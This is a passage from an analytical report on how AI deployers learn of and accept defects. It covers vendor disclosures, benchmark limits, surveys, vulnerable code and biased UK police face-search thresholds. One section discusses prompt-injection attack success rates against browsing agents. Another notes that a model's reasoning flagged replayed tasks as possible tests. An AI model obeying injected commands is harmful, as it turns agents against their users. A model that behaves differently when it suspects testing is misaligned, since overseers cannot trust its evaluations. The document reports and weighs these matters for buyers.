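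Agencies can't always use a good answer, either. Kuehnert and colleagues cite earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, which found that US agencies struggled to interpret what vendors wrote in such documents. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the content. Some officials don't want technical detail. A finance specialist in one city wanted to know how a product would solve the problem, not how it worked. The difficulty predates chatbots. For a 2018 study, Brauneis and Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their own algorithms, such as what data had gone into them.

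Several proposals for reforming AI procurement, including work by the World Economic Forum and the engineering association IEEE, also call for vendors to provide structured documents. The FactSheet results suggest that requesting these documents is not enough when answers are voluntary and public. But the 39 forms cover only a small share of the hundreds of vendors that have used the FactSheet, and vendors may say more in private. One privacy specialist described a vendor that tried in good faith to answer the questions because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the form to start a conversation, then add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

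### Why high scores mislead buyers

Buyers who can't get an error rate from a vendor may turn to benchmarks, standard sets of questions on which developers publish their models' scores. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that a question nearly every model answers correctly no longer helps to tell models apart, so a benchmark's value comes to depend on its few hardest questions.

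In OpenAI's card, Astra and four earlier OpenAI models all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on a health test called HealthBench Consensus. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, the same five models scored between 51.8 and 64.7. A hospital that saw only the Consensus scores might reasonably buy the cheapest model.

Models with high scores can also be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model got every variant right on every repeat.

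The stricter measure is closer to what a buyer needs for automated work, where there may be nobody to notice a wrong answer and ask again. Suppose a process has ten steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole process succeeds only 74% of the time.

Models look more alike when the measure is more forgiving. Kelly and colleagues chart 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including smaller and faster ones. When one success in several tries was enough, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. When the models had to succeed every time, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer choosing a small model to save money could easily miss that difference.

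These numbers overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These failures therefore matter more to a firm that wants AI to read photographs of damaged cars than to one that wants it to sort emails.

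### Prompt injection, a weakness without a complete fix

Prompt injection is a defect buyers can learn about in some detail before they deploy. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in an email or web page, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore them all.

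Developers have made attacks much harder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also produced the 8.5% figure for Astra, but a buyer can't reliably rank the two companies' models on these numbers without knowing that the models faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

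Even if no attack succeeds in any of the 129 scenarios, a buyer can only rule out an attack success rate above about 2.3%. That figure comes from the rule in the previous section (three divided by the number of error-free checks), counting each scenario as one independent check. The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but real attackers look for new ones.

A buyer also has to notice which rate a developer reports. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material. That figure counts single exchanges, while the 8.5% success rate for Gray Swan's attacks allows 15 attempts. Repetition explains only part of the gap. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to withstand, since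 it had selected them from public competitions. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers should plan around the 8.5% rate, because a stranger can send more than one message.

Disclosure on this defect has improved even though the average transparency score has fallen. VentureBeat compared system cards from an earlier generation and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not show how attack success changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over older models without giving absolute success rates. OpenAI's card for Astra gives results for one, 10 and 15 attempts.

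With numbers like these available, a buyer that deploys an agent to read outside email knowingly accepts the defect. That may be sensible if the agent can only draft replies, but it is much harder to defend if the agent can also open customer records and send files, because one successful attack could expose those records.

### Buyers who run their own tests

Buyers can't learn from published results how a system will perform with their own documents, instructions and staff. Help Net Security reports that organizations are building test environments around their own operations, and that they also rely more on contract terms when they can't see inside a model.

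The cost of measuring an error rate depends mainly on how long it takes to check an answer. In the previous section's invented example, the firm could pay reviewers $1 per answer. To measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it would need to check about 1,800 answers. That would cost about $1,800, a trivial sum next to a yearly saving of $3.5 million. Expert work takes much longer to check, with an average review time of 109 minutes per output in OpenAI's GDPval test. At that rate, checking 1,800 outputs would take about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of one expert's time.

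A buyer needs to test roughly the same number of cases whether it will use the system for 100,000 cases or 10 million. Testing therefore costs a national ministry or a large bank much less per case of use than it costs a small town. Small buyers are also the least likely to employ someone who can design a test, so they depend most on what the vendor tells them about defects.

Buyers can save money by replaying old cases, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. They often know how their past cases turned out, so they can check the AI's answers more quickly. However, the model may identify the replay as a possible test. Astra's reasoning did so in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. A pilot on live work should be more realistic, but its errors can harm people unless someone catches them first, as the Home Office's specialists did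 when they read every summary.

Ordinary cases also won't reveal much about how a model handles deliberate attacks, because few of them contain one. A buyer who wants to test for this needs people who know how to attack a model, or must rely on firms such as Gray Swan.

Test results from one version of a model become less reliable when a new version replaces it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A buyer that tested the older model and assumed the upgrade was better in every respect would have been wrong. Some buyers may also prefer not to test, since the law can treat a deployer more severely if it knew about a defect.

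Buyers could reduce the expense of testing by sharing what they find. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help governments exchange experiences with products they have bought. Cities don't compete for customers, so they lose little by telling each other about defects, such as a permit-checking tool that misreads floor plans. A private company has less reason to share, because its rivals would get its test results for free.

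## What adoption surveys say about awareness and mitigation

Surveys provide fairly good evidence that most organizations using AI know it makes mistakes, and that most say they are doing something about them. They provide much less evidence of what these organizations know about particular defects, or of how well their precautions work. Consultancies and software vendors pay for most of these surveys, and many of these companies sell help with the problems the surveys measure.

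### Which risks organizations act on

Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) and the consulting firm McKinsey jointly surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026, with no responses from China. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that 74% considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives the share of organizations that actively mitigate each risk.

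| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| The organization's reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
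| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 9 |

Fewer than one in five organizations considered any of the other five risks relevant: job displacement, environmental impact, national security, physical safety and political stability. For these risks too, fewer organizations were mitigating each one than considered it relevant, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

More organizations worry about inaccuracy than about any other risk in the table, and it has the smallest gap between the share that consider it relevant and the share that are mitigating it. A year earlier, those shares were 60% and 55%, so mitigation has kept up with concern.

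The gap is widest for actions that the AI takes on its own or that nobody intended, which at least 15% of the organizations consider a relevant risk but are not actively mitigating. Some of these organizations may still be testing agents and have little to mitigate yet. McKinsey says mitigation lags most for intellectual property and privacy, but the AI Index's figures show slightly smaller gaps for both.

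The share of organizations that consider fairness relevant fell from 34% to 30% in a year, and the share that mitigate unfairness fell from 29% to 22%. Unfair errors mostly hurt job applicants, patients and other third parties, so one would expect this decline if deployers act mainly on their own losses. The evidence is weak, though, because the mix of organizations may have changed between the two surveys, and fairness hardly arises in some uses of AI, such as writing code.

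Adoption surveys count an organization as mitigating a risk if its respondent says it is, however little it does. New York City, for example, would have counted as mitigating its chatbot's errors if its respondent had cited the disclaimer it added. Respondents also often run the precautions they report on, which gives them a reason to overstate them.

McKinsey got lower figures when it surveyed a broader group for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). The 1,993 respondents came from all levels of their organizations in 105 countries and answered between 25 June and 29 July 2025. Among those whose organizations regularly used AI, 54% said their organization was working to mitigate inaccuracy, and 51% said it was working to mitigate cybersecurity risks. The figures may be lower because staff outside AI governance don't know what precautions their employer takes, or because organizations with someone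 in charge of AI governance take more precautions.

Respondents to the same McKinsey survey reported that their organizations managed four AI risks on average, up from two in 2022. But fewer than half said their organizations had defined when a person must check AI output for accuracy, apart from a small group whose organizations earned unusually high returns from AI.

Organizations were also more likely to mitigate a risk if it had already hurt them. Deployers may be learning from their losses, which would fit the decision rule. But an organization that checks for errors will also find more of them, so mitigation may partly explain why these organizations report more harm.

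### Why incident rates run from 8% to nearly every firm

Only 8% of the organizations in McKinsey's trust survey reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. In McKinsey's general survey, 51% of respondents whose organizations used AI reported at least one negative consequence in the past year, and 30% reported one from inaccuracy. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026*. They report which risks organizations mitigate, but give no rate of negative consequences.

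Other surveys found higher and lower rates. In July and August 2025, EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 975 executives who oversaw AI at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. Nearly every company had lost some money on AI, according to Sterling's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*. Aikido and Checkmarx, which both sell code-security tools, surveyed people who write or secure software. In Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), one in five of the 450 respondents reported a serious incident linked to AI-written code. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports that 93% of organizations had recently suffered a breach through their own applications.

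| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, trust survey | People in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations | An AI incident that caused harm | 8% |
| Aikido | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers | A serious incident linked to AI-written code | 20% |
| McKinsey, general survey | 1,753 people whose organizations use AI | Any negative consequence of AI | 51% |
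| Checkmarx | 2,350 security leaders, security managers and developers | A breach through the organization's own software | 93% |
| EY | 975 executives at large companies | Any financial loss from AI risks | Nearly all |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The 8% figure uses the OECD's definition, which counts an incident only if an AI system led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If a chatbot invents a sales figure and an analyst spends the morning correcting it, that could count as a negative consequence in the general survey but probably not as an incident under the OECD definition. EY counted losses of any size, including those from compliance failures and setbacks to sustainability goals. The breaches Checkmarx counted didn't have to involve AI.

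Larger organizations also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose each AI system has a 5% chance of causing a problem in a given year, independently of the others. An organization with two systems has about a 10% chance of at least one problem, while an organization with 50 has a 92% chance. EY surveyed only large companies. The same pattern appears in McKinsey's general survey, where the organizations that profited most from AI had deployed it for twice as many uses as others and were more likely to report negative consequences.

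Reported breach rates also vary with the respondent's job. In Checkmarx's *Just Launched*, 11% of chief information security officers said their organizations had gone a year without a breach, compared with 8% of developers and 1% of application security managers.

Survey sponsors have reasons to prefer some results. Checkmarx and Aikido benefit if customers fear insecure code, and McKinsey and EY sell advice. McKinsey reports that organizations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to earn substantial profits from AI. It calls this investment a key enabler of value, but the relationship could reflect company size, because few small companies can spend that much. Still, a commercial interest doesn't necessarily lead a sponsor to report a high incident rate, since McKinsey's was 8%.

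The size of the losses may be a better guide to risk tolerance than the number of firms that had losses. EY estimated the combined losses at $4.4 billion, or about $4.5 million per company. Every company had annual sales above $1 billion, so the average loss was less than half a percent of even the smallest company's sales. The executives remained optimistic about AI, which makes sense if its losses are that small. But a few companies could have lost far more than the average, and EY asked about losses to the companies themselves, so harm to customers and other third parties would add to the total.

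Incidents may also have become more frequent at the organizations that have them. Stanford HAI reports that the share of these organizations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50% in a year. Only 40 organizations, 8% of the 500, had incidents, so the 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points and part of the increase could be chance. The share of organizations that rated their incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

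### Code that firms ship despite known flaws

Checkmarx's survey comes closest to measuring how many organizations knowingly accept defects, although it asks about software of all kinds. Three quarters of organizations often or sometimes deploy code that they know is vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code* (2026). The research firm Censuswide surveyed 2,350 people in 14 countries between 10 and 30 March 2026.

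Journalists disagree about what another of the survey's figures, 30%, measures. Anderson (2026), in *Devs know AI code is riddled with holes, but ship it anyway*, gives it as the share of respondents who knowingly ship vulnerable code. CSO Online's *Enterprises know AI-generated code is vulnerable; they’re shipping it anyway* (2026) gives it as the share who ship such code and hope that nobody finds the flaw. Checkmarx's own summary matches CSO Online's description, listing 75% for knowingly deploying vulnerable code and 30% for doing so in the hope that nobody finds the flaw.

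The 30% comes from a question about why organizations had deployed vulnerable code. Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* lists five reasons:

| Reason for deploying vulnerable code | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Other safeguards seemed to reduce the risk enough | 30% |
| They hoped nobody would discover the flaw | 30% |
| They had a deadline to meet | 27% |
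| The flaw was too difficult or slow to fix | 27% |
| Nobody detected the flaw until after deployment | 27% |

These shares add up to 141%, so respondents could give more than one reason. If Checkmarx asked only those who admitted deploying vulnerable code, 30% of them would be about 23% of all respondents.

The reasons make the 75% less damning than it sounds. An organization that relies on other safeguards, such as a firewall that blocks the likely attack, is mitigating the flaw, which may be sensible. One that found the flaw only after deployment didn't knowingly deploy it, though it may have knowingly left the flaw in place. Shipping a flaw in the hope that nobody notices is much harder to defend, particularly if the software holds other people's data.

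The survey also doesn't show how much of this vulnerable code AI wrote. Respondents estimated that AI had generated 49% of their code in use, and Checkmarx found that organizations with more AI-written code shipped known flaws more often. Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* gives the share that often did so:

| Share of code written by AI | Often deploy vulnerable code |
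|---|---|
| 1–20% | 14% |
| 21–40% | 19% |
| 41–60% | 23% |
| 61–80% | 36% |
| 81–100% | 47% |

Checkmarx concludes that AI-written code multiplies risk. This is plausible because AI can produce code faster than people can review and repair it, and 70% of the developers said AI tools had introduced more vulnerabilities. But a company in a hurry might both rely more on AI and tolerate more flaws, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

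It is also unclear whether knowingly shipping vulnerable code is becoming more common. Checkmarx reports a fall from 81% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. For 2024, one of its press releases gives 91%, but its blog post *Developers knowingly push vulnerable code, despite growing breach risk* gives 67%, so the rate either fell or rose between 2024 and 2025, depending on which figure is right.

Respondents answered shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities much faster than earlier models. A vulnerability that a company could reasonably leave unfixed for three months in early 2026 may since have become too dangerous to leave that long. Only 9% of organizations fixed more than 90% of their vulnerabilities within 90 days, so many would have to fix them much faster to keep their risk at the level they had accepted.

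### Rollouts that concern has slowed

Many organizations do hold back because of defects. In the trust survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to fully scaling AI agents. Technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty came next, at 38% each, and 32% cited unclear or insufficient business value. Stanford HAI calls security the primary obstacle, but respondents chose about three obstacles each (the shares for all obstacles add up to about 300%), so those who named security didn't necessarily consider it the biggest.

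Surveys provide some direct evidence of delay. Most of the chief information officers in the Dataiku survey reported delayed or stopped projects. Stanford HAI reports that 16% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had lengthened the time to market for products, up from 12% a year earlier. But 19% said the policies had shortened it, perhaps because clear rules reduce arguments over each new product.

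Cybersecurity Dive reports that businesses are adopting AI tools quickly, even though three quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told the accounting firm KPMG that they worried about the tools' security and privacy risks. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Large organizations may have found ways to control the risks, or may have decided to accept them. An organization can also name security as an obstacle to "fully scaled" agents while already using them in several departments.

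About 20% of the organizations in the 2026 survey had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. A deployer that restricts an expensive model may therefore look cautious about defects even if the model's errors had nothing to do with the decision.

Surveys of AI users also miss organizations that have refused AI altogether. McKinsey asked only people whose organizations regularly use AI about harm and mitigation, which excluded about one in ten respondents in 2026. Some of the excluded respondents' organizations may have rejected AI because of its defects, while others may have had no use for it or never considered it.

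### What financial firms tell their regulators

Official surveys are useful because their sponsors don't sell fixes for the problems they ask about. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British financial firms, surveyed them about AI in 2019, 2022 and 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes the latest of these surveys, which added questions about generative AI.

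In the 2024 results, 46% of firms only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% fully understood them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The main reason was that firms used models from other companies. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, also reports that the problem was especially serious for firms relying on outside suppliers. Vendors had the same difficulty with the GovAI Coalition's form.

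Firms have little reason to admit to a regulator that they don't fully understand their own systems, so the 46% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. But understanding a technology is different from knowing its error rate. A bank may not know how a fraud detector reaches its conclusions but still know exactly how many honest customers it flags, and a firm may understand a model's design very well without ever having tested it on its own customers.

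British financial firms had also limited what AI could do, with only 2% of uses involving fully autonomous decisions. Firms rated 62% of uses as having low materiality, meaning little potential impact, and 16% as having high materiality. The firms are behaving sensibly if the poorly understood systems are mostly the low-impact ones, but these totals don't show whether they are. The firms also judged the impact themselves, so a use rated minor for the bank could still matter a great deal to a customer whose loan it affects.

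Concern in the industry has since grown. *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI* (Davidson, 2026) reports on a separate Bank of England survey about threats to the financial system. In results published on 1 April 2026, significantly more firms named AI as the hardest risk to manage and as the most likely to materialize. The Bank and the FCA have also run a new voluntary survey of AI use, which covered AI agents and closed on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

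### What kind of knowledge a survey can establish

Surveys are best at showing general awareness that AI makes errors. Of the 74% of organizations that call inaccuracy a relevant risk, some will have measured an error rate, as the Home Office did with its 9%, and others will only have read about hallucinations in the news. The published answers don't distinguish these two groups, and none of these surveys reports error rates that deployers measured.

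McKinsey's 30% is stronger evidence, because those organizations knew of the defect from seeing inaccuracy cause trouble in their own work. But some may have repaired or withdrawn the system afterward, so the figure doesn't measure how many knowingly accepted the defect. Checkmarx did ask about deploying software with a known flaw, but either a person or an AI may have written that software. A company that ships it has not necessarily accepted a known defect in an AI system.

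Choosing not to test is especially hard to detect, since people who have avoided learning about a defect have little reason to say so. Checkmarx found that 95% of CISOs felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security findings when deadlines were at stake, and 47% felt it frequently. This pressure shows how the people who approve a deployment could remain unaware of a defect their own staff had reported. It isn't evidence of a choice not to test, because someone had already found the flaws.

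Some organizations don't know which AI systems their staff use. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 750 respondents for AvePoint, a company that sells software for managing and protecting data. The share who didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. An organization in that position can't knowingly accept the defects of those tools, although its employees might. The increase could also mean that more managers have realized how little they know about their employees' AI use.

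A survey could measure knowing acceptance of defects more directly by asking, for one system at a time, how often it is wrong, how the organization found out, and what it did next. Many respondents could not answer, and others would have legal reasons not to. Test records, internal messages and public statements are better evidence of what a particular deployer knew when it decided to deploy a system or keep it running.

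## Cases in which the deployer knew

British police forces kept using face-search software after learning that it produced far more false matches for some groups than others. Test reports, internal police documents and ministers' answers to Parliament record who knew about the defect and when, making this one of the best-documented cases of an organization knowingly accepting a defect.

### How police search for a face

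The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police have taken of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, can search these photographs for similar faces. The Home Office buys the search software from Cognitec. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

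The software scores each photograph in the database for its similarity to the suspect's picture, and suggests as possible matches those that reach a set score, called the match threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people police are looking for, but also more people who merely look like them. A false match can make someone a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

These searches save police a lot of time. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which officers identified people in minutes instead of about 14 days. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists the identification of someone who burgled 79 properties as a success.

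### False matches by group

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches that compared photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, with about 180,000 real custody photographs. The collection included a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

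| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
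| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match about 100 times as often as searches for white women. The false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so neither race nor sex alone explains the pattern. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

The ratio between groups shrinks at lower thresholds, but the harm grows. At 0.70, nearly three quarters of searches for Black women who weren't in the collection produced a false match, about five times the rate for white women.

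The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the threshold they use. According to the Home Office's summary, though, the chance of finding the right person at the police's setting is over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the chance is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the summary's figure comes from the same test, the police chose a setting at which about one in ten or more of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

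Error rates in police work could be very different from these. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Security camera pictures are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were mostly sharp and well posed. But the test collection contained equal numbers of Black and white women, while the police arrest far more white women. Since false matches usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, the real ratio between the two groups is probably well below 100.

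The laboratory also estimated which groups would appear as false top matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the false top matches. Asian men would make up 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top matches, and Black women 1% and 9%. White men would still be the largest group among the false top matches because police search for them most often.

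### Why police chiefs reversed the fix

Signs of bias appeared years before the laboratory's test. After an upgrade in 2021, the Home Office's own tests found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report these results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Most of the later dates come from their report and from *Police*, an answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Jones (2026).

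| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares draft findings of possible bias with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their national council orders a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | The council reverses its order after forces complain, and Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
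| Late November 2025 | The privacy regulator learns of the bias |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, according to documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

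Whether they were right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the council's percentages combine correct and false matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost only 7 percentage points of the correct ones. If the same was true of police searches, the higher threshold would mostly have removed false matches. But the right person can get a low score when the picture is blurred, so the higher threshold may also have hidden many useful leads.

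The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland got 57 leads from 3,813 searches of the national database, or 1.5%. Unless other forces do much better, most of the possible matches at the lower threshold produce no leads. But one correct match in a murder case could justify many wasted searches.

The forces had more reason to count lost leads than false matches. Under the decision rule, a deployer considers only its own loss from each error. A false match wastes some police time, but most of the harm falls on the person wrongly investigated. The council acknowledged the reduction in bias in its documents, so the chiefs knew they were giving it up when they reversed the order.

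Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches divert police resources. If so, some of the forces' extra leads wasted police resources, but measuring how much would require a count of correct and false matches.

### The police and Home Office defense

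The Home Office argues that trained staff catch the software's mistakes. An operator compares each suggested photograph with the suspect's picture, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Police must then look for other evidence, because they treat a match as intelligence rather than proof. The Home Office adds that these safeguards predate the test and that the technology helps catch dangerous criminals.

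The laboratory didn't test whether officers catch false matches. The software picks the most similar faces from millions of photographs, so even a false match will usually look somewhat like the suspect, which makes it harder to catch.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the council's documents. This supports the Home Office's argument, but it doesn't show how many people police questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck more than design.

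A wrongful arrest came to light a few months later. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) reports that officers arrested a man over a break-in 100 miles away, in a city where he had never been, after face-search software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. It is unclear whether the match came from the national database, but the arrest shows that human review can fail to stop a false match.

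### What the regulator and inspectors found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, so during that time it could not question the decision to restore the lower threshold. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

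The number of police searches continued to rise. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. The total for the year to March 2026 was 291,341, about 15% higher. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the police inspectorate itself encouraged forces to "fully exploit" these searches.

The Home Office later asked the same inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November, and CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software and so has an interest in the subject, summarizes them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks, which weakens the claim that human review protects the public. They also confirmed that the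 software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Poor records make the harm difficult to measure. Police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of the reason. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

According to the inspectors, 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the higher threshold and 56% before that threshold was introduced. The figures may cover different sets of searches, but they suggest that police had not returned to a setting close to the higher threshold.

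The ICO also found weaknesses when it audited five police forces. It reported in August 2026 that they complied with data protection law less well when searching stored images than when using live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a new law and an independent watchdog.

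### A better algorithm and an unused upgrade

The Home Office responded to the test by buying a replacement from Idemia, another supplier. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and collection. Across a wide range of thresholds, Idemia's algorithm found the right person every time and produced no false matches for any group.

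Differences between groups returned outside that range. At a low threshold that produced false matches in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed the right person more often when searching for Black women than for Black men. The Home Office's assurance that the new algorithm has no significant bias therefore depends on the threshold. If police forces again wanted more leads and persuaded their chiefs to lower it far enough, some of the bias could return.

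A perfect test score also doesn't guarantee perfect results in police work, where the pictures are worse and the database is much larger. The Home Office planned to try the algorithm in real investigations in early 2026.

Police may have had an easier way to reduce the bias. They were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, it had already improved an alignment property of its software, and the improvement went uninstalled for lack of demand from the police.

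### Essex Police pauses its cameras

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras before the regulator's audit, after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias. The cameras scan people as they walk past and compare their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find.

The force commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report that the system recognized about half of the people on the watchlist and very rarely flagged anyone wrongly. It was significantly more likely to recognize Black people on the list than people from other groups.

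This bias differs from the one in the national database. It mainly makes wanted people more likely to be caught if they are Black than if they are white, rather than making innocent people more likely to become suspects. There was also some evidence that false matches were unequal, since four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, a result at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology and found a similar pattern in correct matches, but the difference could have been due to chance.

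Essex therefore paused its camera vans on weaker evidence than police chiefs had in 2024. It also had less to lose, because it could still investigate crimes without the vans, while a stricter threshold on the national database affected every force at once. The national council's decision also involved more people, and the council faced complaints from many forces.

Essex Police paused its use of the cameras only temporarily. It worked with the supplier to update the software, revised its procedures, and announced in March 2026 that it was confident it could start using the cameras again. It promised to keep monitoring the results. This is closer to mitigation than to permanent refusal, but the force stopped exposing people to the defect while it investigated, whereas the national council did so for only a month.

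### A chatbot, an insurer and a carmaker

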